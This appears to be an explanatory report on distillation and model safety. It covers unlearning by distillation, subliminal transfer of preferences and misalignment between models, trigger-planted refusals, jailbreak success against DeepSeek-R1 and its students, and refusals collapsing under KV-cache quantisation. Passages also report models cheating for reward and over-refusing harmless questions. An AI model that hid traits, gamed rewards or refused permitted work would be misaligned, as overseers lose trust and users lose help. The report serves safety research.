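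In a newer variant, on-policy distillation, the student writes the text. The teacher supplies only the probability it would have given each token the student chose.

In every form of distillation, the teacher influences the student only through its outputs on the texts used. A teacher fluent in Korean would pass on very little of that ability through English text alone.

### Distilling an unlearned model

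Lee and colleagues used this limit to make unlearning more durable. In their experiment with an ideal teacher, the oracle, a student starting from random weights had relearned Korean about as slowly as the oracle learned it. They then replaced the oracle with a model a developer could actually have, one that had gone through ordinary unlearning.

They tried three unlearning methods: gradient difference, RMU and maximum entropy. Maximum entropy trains the model to spread its probability evenly over all tokens when it reads unwanted text. In the language version, it raised the prediction error on Korean from 3.47 to 12.38, but the error on English only from 4.94 to 4.99. An error of 3.47 is equivalent to guessing at random among about 32 tokens, and an error of 12.38 to guessing among about 238,000. In the arithmetic version, which used a 300-million-parameter model, accuracy on multiplication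 and division fell from 87% to about 1%, and accuracy on addition and subtraction fell from 87.5% to 79.5%.

The researchers distilled each unlearned model into a new network with the same design but random weights. They used the original mixture of training text, so half the text in the language experiment was still Korean. The student didn't learn Korean because it was trained to match the teacher's useless predictions, not to predict the next Korean word.

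In the same relearning test, the distilled students relearned the missing skill much more slowly than their unlearned teachers did, and in some cases almost as slowly as the oracle.

The result depended on how well the teacher had unlearned the unwanted skills. In arithmetic, RMU left a model 62% accurate on the wanted operations and 6.8% accurate on the unwanted ones, both worse than with maximum entropy. Distilling the RMU model still helped, but less than distilling the maximum entropy model. This makes sense, because a student imitates any unwanted ability that still shows in its teacher's outputs, along with any damage to the wanted skills.

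The method also needs fewer labels than filtering, which requires a developer to check all the pretraining data. Lee and colleagues needed labels for less than 0.01% of it. But the method doesn't save computation, because the student trains for as many steps as the original model did.

### UNDO, a partial fresh start

To reduce that cost, Lee and colleagues developed UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs). Instead of starting the student from random weights, UNDO damages a copy of the unlearned model and repairs it by distillation. The damaged weights are

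θ = (1 − α)θ_suppressed + αβN

where θ_suppressed is the unlearned model's weights and N is random noise of the kind used to start a new network. The mixing coefficient α sets how much damage to do, and β scales the noise. If α is 0, nothing changes. If α and β are both 1, the result is a completely fresh start.

Suppose a weight is 0.5, the noise drawn for it is −0.3, α is 0.6 and β is 0.1. The new weight is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 × (−0.3) = 0.182. Most of the change comes from shrinking the weight, and Lee and colleagues found that shrinking could be effective even without noise.

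Shrinking the weights can't by itself remove the capability, because anyone who knows α can undo it by dividing every weight by 1 − α. More likely, shrinking damages the network so much that distillation has to rebuild it, and the rebuilding overwrites what the old weights encoded.

More damage gave more protection against relearning but needed more repair. In the language version, resistance rose roughly in line with the computation spent. In arithmetic, the benefit became meaningful only when α was about 0.55 or more. At the strongest setting, a model treated with UNDO resisted relearning as well as one retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, and used 60–80% of the computation that retraining took. Lee and colleagues measured computation in training steps, which leaves out running the teacher at each step.

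The evidence on hazardous knowledge is weaker. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B, an open model with about 2 billion parameters, and tested the model on WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions. UNDO made both subjects harder to relearn. But the model scored on average 4.88% lower on general knowledge, and other methods offered a similar balance between protection and general ability.

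Too little repair is a plausible reason. The researchers had no access to Gemma's original training data and distilled on 300 million tokens, about 0.015% as many as Google had used. In the small models, an α of 0.6 had required 20% to 35% of the pretraining data. With so little data, Gemma didn't regain its general abilities when α was above 0.25, so the researchers used that value. It is unknown whether UNDO would work better with a full repair.

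### Traits hidden in number sequences

In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (*Nature*, April 2026), Cloud and colleagues found that checking a teacher's outputs is not enough for a developer to know what a student will learn, although Lee and colleagues' results could suggest that it is. Cloud and colleagues call this transmission of traits through hidden signals subliminal learning.

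In one experiment, researchers used a system prompt, an instruction that precedes the conversation, to tell a teacher model that it loved owls. The teacher then continued sequences of numbers, and the researchers deleted any answer that referred to the trait. They trained a student, a copy of the same original model without the instruction, on the remaining numbers. When asked for its favourite animal, the student chose owls more often than it had before training. Preferences also passed through computer code and written reasoning, as did misalignment, a general tendency to behave harmfully.

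van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, confirmed the effect in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma3-4B. They trained each student on 10,000 filtered sequences. Their most striking result concerns politicians. A Qwen student trained on numbers from an ordinary teacher mentioned Trump in about 0.06% of its answers, while one trained on numbers from a Trump-loving teacher did so in about 78%.

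The effect was weaker when teachers wrote chess moves instead of numbers, and almost absent in a third model, Ministral 8B. Some Qwen students became less likely to name the animal their teacher favoured, such as the elephant, dog or tiger. Training on numbers from a biased teacher also had a side effect: Qwen declined fewer questions about its favourite politician, when it normally declined about 20–25% of them.

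The number sequences themselves show no obvious sign of the teacher's preference. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell numbers written by a panda-loving teacher from ordinary ones. It scored 0.53, where 0.5 is chance, and they concluded that the two kinds weren't meaningfully separable.

That is true of single sequences but may not be of a whole dataset. If 0.53 reflects a real difference and the classifier's scores follow a bell curve, two collections of 10,000 sequences would differ in average score by about seven standard errors. An auditor with ordinary numbers from the same model to compare might therefore notice that something had changed the data, though working out which trait was responsible would be much harder.

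### Why a shared starting model matters

Cloud and colleagues found that traits pass mainly when the teacher and student begin as the same model. A simple calculation suggests why. Let θ₀ be the student's weights and θ₀ + δ the teacher's, where δ is the small change that gave the teacher its trait. Let the matrix J describe how the outputs on number prompts respond to each weight. The outputs then differ by about Jδ, and a small training step of size η that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by

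Δθ = η JᵀJδ

The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

δ · Δθ = η ‖Jδ‖² ≥ 0

The overlap can't be negative, so imitating the teacher on any prompts moves the student partly in the direction that gave the teacher its trait, unless δ leaves the teacher's outputs on those prompts unchanged. If the student starts from different weights, its J is different, and the overlap could be zero or negative.

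*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) reports a toy experiment in which students learned to recognise handwritten digits by imitating only their teacher's auxiliary outputs, which are separate from the outputs that name the digit. Their accuracy averaged 55%, compared with 10% for guessing, although individual students ranged from 26% to 76%. The imitation gradient pointed partly towards better digit recognition on 78% of the training steps. The two directions were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine of only 0.0075, but the small agreement evidently added up over training.

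Liu and colleagues studied the same build-up in language models. For each number sequence r, they calculated a preference gap:

G = log P(r | biased instruction) − average of log P(r | neutral instruction)

A sequence that is twice as likely under the biased instruction as under neutral ones has a gap of 1 bit. The average gap over sequences the biased teacher writes equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its biased and neutral distributions, so it is positive whenever the instruction changes the distribution of the numbers at all.

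A sequence's gap only weakly predicted the effect of training on that one sequence (correlations of 0.05 to 0.27). After 200 training steps, the gap correlated much more strongly with the student's movement towards the trait (0.77 to 0.85). Some of that increase comes from averaging, since the later figures compare ten groups of sequences instead of 1,000 individual ones.

### Competing explanations

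The calculation with δ applies directly to a teacher whose weights have changed. A teacher that differs from the student only by an instruction in its prompt has the same weights, so researchers still have to explain how the instruction's effect ends up in the student's weights.

Zur and colleagues proposed in 2025 that some tokens are entangled. Tokens, like concepts, have to share directions inside a model, so making "owl" more likely may also make an unrelated number such as 087 more likely, and vice versa. Schrodi and colleagues then showed that traits still passed to the student when they excluded entangled tokens from training. They traced the signal to a small set of divergence tokens, which occur where teachers with different traits would choose different numbers. When they removed those tokens from the training objective, the traits no longer passed.

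These accounts identify where the signal is in the text, and *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) explains how it reaches the student. The researchers found that an instruction to love cats acts mostly like a steering vector, a fixed direction added to the model's activations. They measured this vector by averaging the teacher's activations with the instruction and subtracting the average without it. Training on the teacher's numbers gave the student a vector closely aligned with the teacher's.

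Interventions on both the teacher and the student support this account. When the researchers removed the vector from the teacher's activations while it wrote numbers, almost none of the trait passed to the student. When they reset the student's activations along its own vector to those of the original model, over half of the trait disappeared. The account also helps predict which traits will pass. For four of 16 animals, adding the vector directly to Qwen never made it name the animal, and none of those four preferences passed through numbers.

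This also explains why traits rarely pass between different models, since a vector's side effects differ from one model to another. Blank and colleagues found that vectors from Qwen helped Qwen predict numbers written by a biased Qwen teacher, but vectors from another model, OLMo, made OLMo worse at predicting the same numbers.

Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, emphasise the role of accidental structure in the weights. When they added the same random noise to the weights of teacher and student, subliminal learning grew stronger, by a factor of 1.9 in Gemma 2B and 1.3 in Llama 3.1 8B. The noise should have weakened it if numbers carried a preference through their meaning, for example because cats are said to have nine lives. The link between owls and particular numbers therefore seems to be largely an accident of one model's weights, which another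 model wouldn't share.

Hadley and Gultepe's other results partly conflict with those of Blank and colleagues. When the teacher had a steering vector, students learned that vector, but when the teacher had an instruction, students acquired the preference without learning the vector. The choice of vector may explain part of the difference. Hadley and Gultepe obtained theirs by asking the model about each animal, while Blank and colleagues measured the instruction's effect on the teacher just before it wrote numbers. The choice of vector can't explain all of the difference, because Hadley and Gultepe also failed to produce the preference by training a steering vector directly on the numbers. The two teams also used different models.

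### How fragile the effect is

Most of these experiments trained students with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights W₀ fixed and learns a small correction to each weight matrix:

W = W₀ + (a/r)BA

Here B and A are thin matrices, the rank r is the dimension they share, and a scales the correction. For a 4,000 by 4,000 weight matrix, a rank-8 correction has 64,000 adjustable numbers instead of 16 million.

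Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that subliminal learning first grew and then shrank as they raised the LoRA rank, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on using the same system prompt in training and testing. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-7B students of a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves. The original model mentioned them in 8.9% of its answers.

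| System prompt in training | System prompt in testing | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen…" | the same | 20.8% | 50.4% | 22.0% |
| "You are Qwen…" | none | 12.9% | 12.9% | 10.7% |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | the same | 97.9% | 95.7% | 17.9% |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | "You are Qwen…" | 0.9% | 0.7% | 0.6% |

Nief and colleagues suggest that a small correction can reproduce the teacher's numbers in only a limited number of ways, so at some ranks the student learns a shortcut that also produces the preference. When they switched off the correction only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt, most of the preference disappeared.

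Blank and colleagues agree that preferences passed only with low-rank training, although students still learned the teacher's vector, more weakly and less consistently, when all their weights were trained. They also found that plain gradient descent, the simplest training rule, did not produce the effect because a few very large gradients drowned out the weak signal. The adaptive rules that developers normally use for language models correct for this.

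These results make accidental transfer less likely in a student that trains all its weights, but they don't rule it out in commercial systems. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI hasn't published how that service trains models. The table also suggests that testing under a single system prompt can miss a transferred preference, since a student could name wolves in almost every answer under one prompt and appear to have no such preference under another.

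### Fresh and shared starts

Lee and colleagues' results and subliminal learning are compatible because the students start from different places. Let T be what distinguishes the teacher, O its outputs on the distillation texts, and S the finished student. If the student starts from random weights that have nothing to do with the teacher, everything it learns about the teacher comes through the outputs. The data processing inequality then gives

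I(T;S) ≤ I(T;O)

If the student starts from weights θ₀ that it shares with the teacher, the limit becomes

I(T;S) ≤ I(T;O,θ₀)

The second limit can be higher for two reasons. The shared weights may already contain the capability, as they did when Lee and colleagues' original model imitated the oracle but still relearned Korean quickly. The shared weights can also let the student learn from patterns in the outputs that are uninformative to a reader or an unrelated network. For example, a slight excess of one number pushes a copy of the teacher towards the teacher's trait.

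A student that starts fresh loses only what it can't learn from the teacher's outputs, so it can still pick up a trait that the teacher expresses openly. Starting the student and teacher from different models reduces hidden transfer but doesn't always prevent it. Liu and colleagues found much weaker transfer between different models than between copies of the same one. They also cite a case in which a trait passed between model families through filtered records of AI agents at work. Such records contain much more information than lists of numbers, so the filter may have missed ordinary evidence of the trait.

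Many student models start with some of their teacher's weights. UNDO's student keeps part of its teacher's weights, and NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 2 was pruned, then regained accuracy through distillation. A student made by pruning its teacher inherits whatever the remaining weights encode, even before distillation begins. Lee and colleagues' results suggest that developers shouldn't expect distillation to filter out unwanted capabilities as thoroughly for such a student as for one that starts from random weights.

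### Misaligned and planted behaviour

Misalignment can pass from teacher to student in distillation when both start from the same model. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues trained models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on harmful answers in a narrow area, such as medical advice, and used them as teachers. The students began as the original, well-behaved models and learned from the teachers on harmless prompts.

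Misalignment passed from teacher to student in all three forms of distillation. The effect was stronger when the student matched the teacher's full probabilities than when it trained on the teacher's text. On-policy distillation had about as strong an effect as matching full probabilities, even though the student trained only on its own text. A developer therefore can't make distillation safe by inspecting the training text alone, because the teacher's scores can transmit misalignment.

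To separate the effects of teacher and text, Askin and colleagues kept the teacher fixed and changed the texts, for example to mathematics problems or another model's answers. The texts determined how much misalignment passed to the student, while the teacher determined which kinds of request showed it most strongly. The effect was reversible, since students behaved well again after learning from a well-behaved teacher. Askin and colleagues trained the students with LoRA, so Nief and colleagues' doubts about full training may also apply.

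Filtering the text more strictly may not help. Askin and colleagues cite a study of a production training pipeline where models had learned to cheat to earn rewards, and filtering the cheating episodes out of the data didn't eliminate the later misalignment. Evidence on whether rewriting the data helps is mixed. Hadley and Gultepe cite experiments in which shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroyed the signal, while Liu and colleagues cite one in which transfer between copies of the same model persisted after rewriting.

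Another approach is to control the training itself. Liu and colleagues measured how far a student had moved in the direction of a known trait and added a penalty when it moved outside a narrow range. When the student was trained on number sequences from a misaligned teacher, the penalty cut its share of harmful answers from 29.55% to 6.45%, with little loss of accuracy on the number task. The method requires the developer to know which trait to watch for.

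Testing a student only for the teacher's exact trait could also miss a change in the student. Zhao and Zhong measured how training on a biased teacher's outputs changed the student's probability of giving each of 30 possible answers, such as 30 colours. In 75.3% of 900 tests, some other answer gained more probability than the one the teacher preferred. For instance, a teacher that preferred emerald could raise the student's probability for green by more than for emerald.

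None of these experiments tested planted behaviour that appears only after a trigger, such as an unusual phrase. If the distillation texts don't contain the trigger and the teacher behaves normally without it, a student with a fresh start has no examples of the behaviour to learn from. A student that shares the teacher's starting model might still move towards the behaviour, by the calculation with δ, and a student made by pruning the teacher would begin with much of it already in its weights. Researchers could measure the difference by distilling one such teacher into all three kinds of student, using texts without the trigger, and then testing each student with the trigger.

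## Do distilled models keep the safety behaviour of their teachers?

Distilled models often keep only part of their teachers' safety behaviour, and some become less safe than they were before distillation. The outcome depends largely on whether the training text contains the teacher's refusals and how clearly the teacher reasons about them. Most of the evidence comes from open models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters and from one developer's report on a model with about 501 billion.

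### Missing or overwritten refusals

A student can turn out unsafe because its training data included none of the teacher's refusals. If a developer distils only on mathematics problems, the teacher has nothing to refuse, so a student that starts as a base model has no refusals to imitate. A student that starts as a finished assistant may already refuse harmful requests, but the new training can overwrite that behaviour.

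To tell these causes apart, researchers need to give the same harmful requests to the teacher and to the student before and after distillation. The refusal rates below are invented examples.

| Teacher | Student before | Student after | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 10% | The teacher's refusals didn't reach the student |
| 90% | 85% | 40% | Training overwrote the student's own refusals |
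| 40% | 85% | 40% | The student may have copied an unsafe teacher |

In the second case, the training text may have lacked refusals or contained refusals that did harm. Reading the text would show which, and distilling another copy of the student with refusals added would show whether they help. In the third case, the weakness might even have passed to the student through text on other subjects, by subliminal learning. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) points out that tests of distilled models usually measure task ability and miss safety traits that the student may also have picked up.

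A distilled model may not learn all of its teacher's behaviour. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026), the teachers had been made to refuse requests that contained a trigger, and they refused almost all of them. Students trained on the teachers' text learned little of this behaviour, while students that matched the teachers' full probabilities could learn substantially more. Ordinary refusal may be easy to lose in the same way because it also appears only on certain prompts, although harmful requests are much more varied than a single trigger.

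*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports an example of overwriting in student models that already refused harmful requests. Distillation on harmless tasks made them more useful but also more likely to comply with harmful requests. The prompt template, the fixed text around each user's message, could make this loss of safety worse.

### The DeepSeek-R1 distilled models

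DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, is a reasoning model, meaning it writes out its reasoning before it answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 800,000 samples from R1 to train six smaller models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. In *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) tested these models on multiple-choice questions about risky content and on risky questions that a model should decline.

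The table gives average scores for the six students. R1's own scores can be calculated by subtraction because the study reports averages with and without R1. An answer counts as responsible if it also offers positive guidance.

| Measure | R1 | Students before | Students after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky content identified | 71.4% | 76.2% | 74.0% |
| Risky questions refused | 67.6% | 60.7% | 59.4% |
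| Responsible answers | 67.2% | 55.6% | 50.6% |
| Harmful answers | 0.7% | 5.6% | 3.1% |

The students' score for identifying risky content fell by 2.17 percentage points. This brought them closer to their teacher, R1, which was worse at this than the average student had been before distillation. They also became more like R1 by giving fewer harmful answers, but less like it by refusing less often and giving fewer responsible answers.

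Individual models differed widely from the averages. The 14-billion-parameter student's identification score fell by 9.76 points, while the 8-billion-parameter student's rose by 7.27, perhaps because R1's text improved its Chinese. Harmful answers became less common in four models after distillation. The other two went from giving none to giving them on about 1% of questions. All six became worse at identifying discrimination and refused fewer questions about it.

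These results are evidence of overwriting only if the "before" models are the ones DeepSeek started from. Zhang, Lei and colleagues used "Instruct" versions, which had already been through assistant training. But *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) gives two of the students' starting points as Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, without "Instruct". If these were base models, the students never had the refusal training they seem to have lost. Yamaguchi and colleagues add that R1 had a dedicated stage of safety training, but that no such training is documented for the students.

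R1 may also be a poor teacher of safety when someone tries to get around its refusals. Zhang, Lei and colleagues cite a test by Cisco's subsidiary Robust Intelligence and the University of Pennsylvania in which attacks on R1 succeeded with all 50 harmful prompts.

### What the student learns from a refusal

Training on R1's safe answers made a model distilled from R1 safer, but the improvement was smaller under an automated attack. In *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025) trained four reasoning models, three of them distilled from R1, on 1,000 of R1's safe answers to disguised harmful requests and 100 of its answers to harmless ones. They tested each model on 50 harmful requests. For the 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, the rate of unsafe answers to plain requests fell from 60% to 20%. When an automated attack repeatedly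 reworded the requests, the rate fell only from 66% to 54%.

Hesitant reasoning in the training examples was a main cause of the student's unsafe behaviour. In about two thirds of the answers that passed a safety filter, R1 rejected the harmful request but hesitated over some harmless-looking part of the prompt, such as an instruction to play a character. Removing examples with other kinds of flawed reasoning didn't improve the student, but removing the hesitant ones as well cut the attack success rate from 45% to 21%.

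The researchers then instructed R1 to refuse harmful requests immediately, without looking for another way to help. After training on these new answers, the four models gave in to the rewording attack 13% of the time on average, compared with 63% after training on R1's original answers. R1 was the teacher both times, so the difference came from the answers it wrote. However, refusals of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones rose from about 2% to 7.5%.

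Yamaguchi and colleagues found that whether one R1 student refuses a prompt can depend on how its reasoning begins. They collected 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts and had each model write several chains of reasoning for each prompt, then several answers for each chain. They then chose 32 prompts per model for which the outcome varied between chains but was nearly always the same for a given chain. They cut a chain off after its first sentence, then after its second, and so on, and had the model write the rest ten times from each point.

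Whether DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B complied or refused was often fixed after its first sentence. One opening, which treated the request as the model's own problem to solve, led to an average compliance score of 0.98 out of 1. Another, which described someone else asking, led to refusal in all 15 attempts. The same two sentences had similar effects on another model distilled from R1, with scores of 1.00 and 0.13, so both models may have learned the association from R1. But wording alone doesn't explain every case, because a different opening of the first kind usually led the Llama model to refuse.

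GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, settled on an outcome more gradually. OpenAI trained it to reason about safety policies before answering, which might explain the difference, but the two models differ in many other ways. The 32 prompts were ones on which each model was inconsistent, so they don't represent harmful requests in general.

### A safer teacher and less safe students

Imitating a safer teacher can make a student less safe. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, tried to improve three assistants' refusals across languages. They trained these students on answers from a teacher, OpenAI's o1-mini, to about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages. They then tested the models on 3,150 other prompts, and the teacher gave unsafe answers to 3.1% of them.

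The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers from each student.

| Student | Before | After training on all the teacher's answers | After training on simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5 | 13.9 | 5.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0 | 21.6 | 12.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7 | 8.3 | 4.0 |

All three students gave more unsafe answers after training on everything the teacher wrote, though the increase for Llama was not statistically significant. This suggests that training overwrote the students' existing safety behaviour, because they could already refuse and the training text was full of safe answers. Three larger models, with 12 to 14 billion parameters, also became less safe, by 0.9 to 8.4 percentage points.

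About a third of the teacher's answers were "boundary" examples, which discussed a sensitive subject carefully instead of declining. A student can copy the willingness to engage without learning the judgement that kept the teacher's answer safe. When the researchers removed these examples, Llama and Qwen ended up safer than they started. The smaller dataset probably also meant less training, which may explain part of the improvement.

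Zhang, Liu and colleagues suggest that distillation also magnified the teacher's weaknesses. A student that behaved exactly like o1-mini would have given unsafe answers only 3.1% of the time, so copying can't be the whole explanation. General damage from the training is more plausible, since accuracy on school mathematics fell by about 5 to 8 points in every student, and removing the boundary examples didn't fully restore it in any of them.

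Some of the increase in unsafe answers may be due to greater fluency. In Swahili and Javanese, which weren't in the training data, Qwen gave fewer meaningless or irrelevant answers after distillation but more unsafe ones. A model that can't write coherent Swahili can't give usable harmful advice in it, so a rise in unsafe answers doesn't always mean the model has lost its tendency to refuse.

### Other ways of adding reasoning

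Distillation damages some kinds of safety behaviour less than other methods of turning an assistant into a reasoning model. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared distillation with fine-tuning on written reasoning and with reinforcement learning, in models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The table gives averages on ordinary prompts.

| Method | Toxicity score | Stereotyped answers | Refusals of harmless ethics questions |
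|---|---|---|---|
| None (original assistants) | 17.7% | 4.9% | 0.5% |
| Fine-tuning on reasoning | 41.9% | 4.5% | 82.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 31.4% | 14.4% | 15.8% |
| Distillation | 20.3% | 10.5% | 32.0% |

Distillation barely raised toxicity but doubled the rate of stereotyped answers and made the models refuse many harmless questions. The distilled models also protected privacy better. When the prompt contained examples of protecting personal information, they revealed such information 5.1% of the time, compared with 22.4% for the original assistants.

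On adversarial prompts designed to produce harmful answers, however, the safety score fell from 80% in the original assistants to 20% in the distilled models. A model that refuses more harmless questions can therefore still be much more vulnerable to adversarial prompts.

The categories overlap, because DeepSeek made its distilled models by fine-tuning them on R1's written reasoning. Differences between the two rows may come from the training text or the amount of training as much as from the method. The baselines are also uncertain. In one part of the study, the researchers compare DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student with the general assistant Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, but Zhang, Lei and colleagues trace the student to a mathematics version of Qwen2.5.

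Kini and colleagues link the losses to drift, which they measure as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the reasoning model's answers and the original assistant's. On harmless ethics questions, drift was 27 for a distilled model and 410 for a fine-tuned one, and refusals also rose more after fine-tuning. On toxicity prompts, drift was similar for the distilled model (357) and one trained by reinforcement learning (346), although reinforcement learning raised toxicity far more. Developers can therefore use drift to detect a change in behaviour, but not to tell whether the change is harmful.

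### Shorter reasoning

Long reasoning is expensive to run, so developers try to shorten it. *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (Zeng, Chen et al., 2026) found that this often harms safety, but how much depends on the method. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B.

| Method | Safe answers to harmful requests | Harmful multi-step tasks completed | Multilingual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8% | 55.5% | 65.9% |
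| L1 (distillation using reinforcement learning) | 58.8% | 61.7% | 68.2% |
| Instruction to be concise | 63.0% | 52.0% | 69.0% |
| TokenSkip (leaving out tokens) | 65.3% | 54.3% | 60.3% |
| Preference training that accounts for safety | 65.0% | 55.4% | 65.6% |

L1 made the model less safe but improved its multilingual accuracy, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the loss of safety. The last method kept the model closest to the original overall and shortened its reasoning by 19.3% on reasoning benchmarks. It also made two other models safer.

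The instruction to be concise led to unsafe answers on about 23 more of the 400 harmful requests, even though it changed no weights. That loss is suppression, because the original behaviour returns when the user removes the instruction. L1's loss may be harder to reverse because L1 changes the weights.

Short reasoning can be safe. Zhang, Loye and colleagues also trained their four models on brief reasoning by GPT-4o that considered whether a request was harmful. The models then gave unsafe answers in 6.8% of tests on average, compared with 5.7% after training on R1's improved longer reasoning. Training on a stock refusal with no reasoning worked for Qwen3-14B but left the 7-billion-parameter R1 student's average rate of unsafe answers unchanged at 63.3%. A few sentences about safety may therefore be enough for some models, provided developers keep them when shortening the reasoning.

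### Anthropic's claim about illicit distillation

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. It warned that illicitly distilled models lack necessary safeguards and could spread dangerous capabilities. Elsewhere in the announcement, it more cautiously described such models as "unlikely to retain those safeguards".

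The announcement gives evidence of who collected the data and what they asked for. Anthropic used internet addresses, request records and information from partners to attribute the campaigns to the companies. The announcement reports no safety test of a model trained on the exchanges, so the claim about safeguards is an inference.

The inference is plausible for Claude's own safeguards, because the campaigns mainly targeted reasoning, coding and the use of software tools, and such exchanges would contain few refusals. Safeguards outside the model, such as a separate program that blocks dangerous requests, wouldn't pass to a student model.

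But a model that hasn't inherited Claude's safeguards may still have others, because the company that distils it can add its own safety training. Zhang, Lei and colleagues fine-tuned the six R1 students on about 50,000 examples of safety and reasoning, which raised the students' average refusal rate from 59.4% to 66.9%, above that of the "before" models. An authorised student would have the same gaps as an illicit one trained on the same text.

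The danger also depends on which capabilities pass to the student. If Claude refused questions about biological weapons, a student would learn little about them from its answers. But a student can learn coding and tool use from harmless exchanges, and those skills can also help with cyberattacks.

Anthropic has an interest in this claim. The accused companies are its competitors, and Anthropic argues in the announcement that distillation strengthens the case for export controls on advanced chips, which it supports. That doesn't make the claim false, but it is a reason to test the claim independently. The tests of R1 and its students described above were done outside Anthropic, but they don't show whether either company's safety training survived distillation from Claude. A direct test would compare a student trained on Claude's answers with an otherwise identical model trained without them.

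### Distilling from a separate safety teacher

A developer can also use distillation to pass on safety deliberately. Reflection AI trained two teachers for Beam, one for reasoning and work with software tools and one for safety and conversation. Beam's final version learned from both by on-policy distillation, which trains a model on answers it wrote itself. Only the safety teacher supervised training on the safety prompts.

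Reflection AI minimises the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(Q‖P), where Q is the student's distribution and P is the teacher's. Suppose the first word of an answer to a harmful request can only be "Sorry" or "Sure". The teacher gives "Sure" a probability of 0.001, and the student gives it 0.2.

- D(P‖Q) = 0.999 log₂(0.999/0.8) + 0.001 log₂(0.001/0.2) ≈ 0.31 bits
- D(Q‖P) = 0.8 log₂(0.8/0.999) + 0.2 log₂(0.2/0.001) ≈ 1.27 bits

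The reverse form penalises the student about four times as much here, because the student often does something the teacher would almost never do. The heavier penalty may suit refusal, where a rare mistake can matter a lot.

Reflection AI reports that, on its own safety test, the distilled student refused or redirected 4.4% fewer harmful requests than its safety teacher and answered 9.9% more harmless ones, both in relative terms. If these changes apply to the released model's rates of 88.9% and 81.5%, the teacher refused or redirected about 93% of harmful requests and answered about 74% of harmless ones. The student therefore kept most of its teacher's refusals and was somewhat less overcautious.

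These figures don't show how much of Beam's safety came from distillation, because Reflection AI had already trained the student on the safety teacher's example data. Comparing Beam with a copy distilled without the safety teacher would separate the effect of distillation from that of the earlier training.

A student with two teachers might also behave differently depending on which teacher's prompts a request resembles. Reflection AI checked for this by placing hard reasoning problems inside conversational prompts. The models still reasoned well, but they sometimes did not respond to small changes in the prompt and needed stronger cues before they behaved as the safety and conversation teacher would. A harmful request that looks like an ordinary coding task might therefore get a less careful answer, so developers should test refusal on such requests too.

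Distillation can lose much more of the teacher's excessive caution than it did in Beam. The teacher in *SafeSteer* (2026), a model steered towards refusal, declined nearly all of 805 harmless instructions. Its student, also trained by on-policy distillation, learned the safety behaviour without becoming overcautious on those instructions.

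## What can be restored after a lossy step, and from what?

How a loss can be undone depends on what still exists outside the model. If the compression happens while the model runs, the weights are intact and the operator can switch the compression off. Operators can recover rounded or pruned weights exactly only from the original file, though training can repair the model's behaviour without it. Information that distillation or filtering left out has to come from the teacher model, the excluded data or another source.

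### Rounding the working memory

A language model writes one token at a time, and each new token depends on the earlier ones. To avoid reprocessing the whole text at every step, the model stores two lists of numbers for each earlier token in each layer, a key and a value. This store, called the KV cache, can take up most of the memory in long conversations, so operators often round its numbers to fewer bits.

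*Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* tested the effect on 11 models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters, using 320 harmful requests from the HarmBench collection. The table gives results for six of the models. "Lost" is the share of the original model's refusals that turned into compliance.

| Model | Refusal rate, 16-bit cache | Refusal rate, 4-bit | Refusal rate, 2-bit | Lost at 4 bits | Lost at 2 bits |
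|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 72.8% | 73.1% | 13.4% | 0.4% | 91.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.3% | 65.0% | 34.7% | 5.3% | 72.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 35.6% | 33.4% | 18.4% | 20.2% | 82.5% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 63.4% | 67.8% | 50.0% | 2.0% | 49.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 62.5% | 18.1% | 18.4% | 85.5% | 86.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 66.9% | 69.4% | 8.8% | 1.4% | 91.6% |

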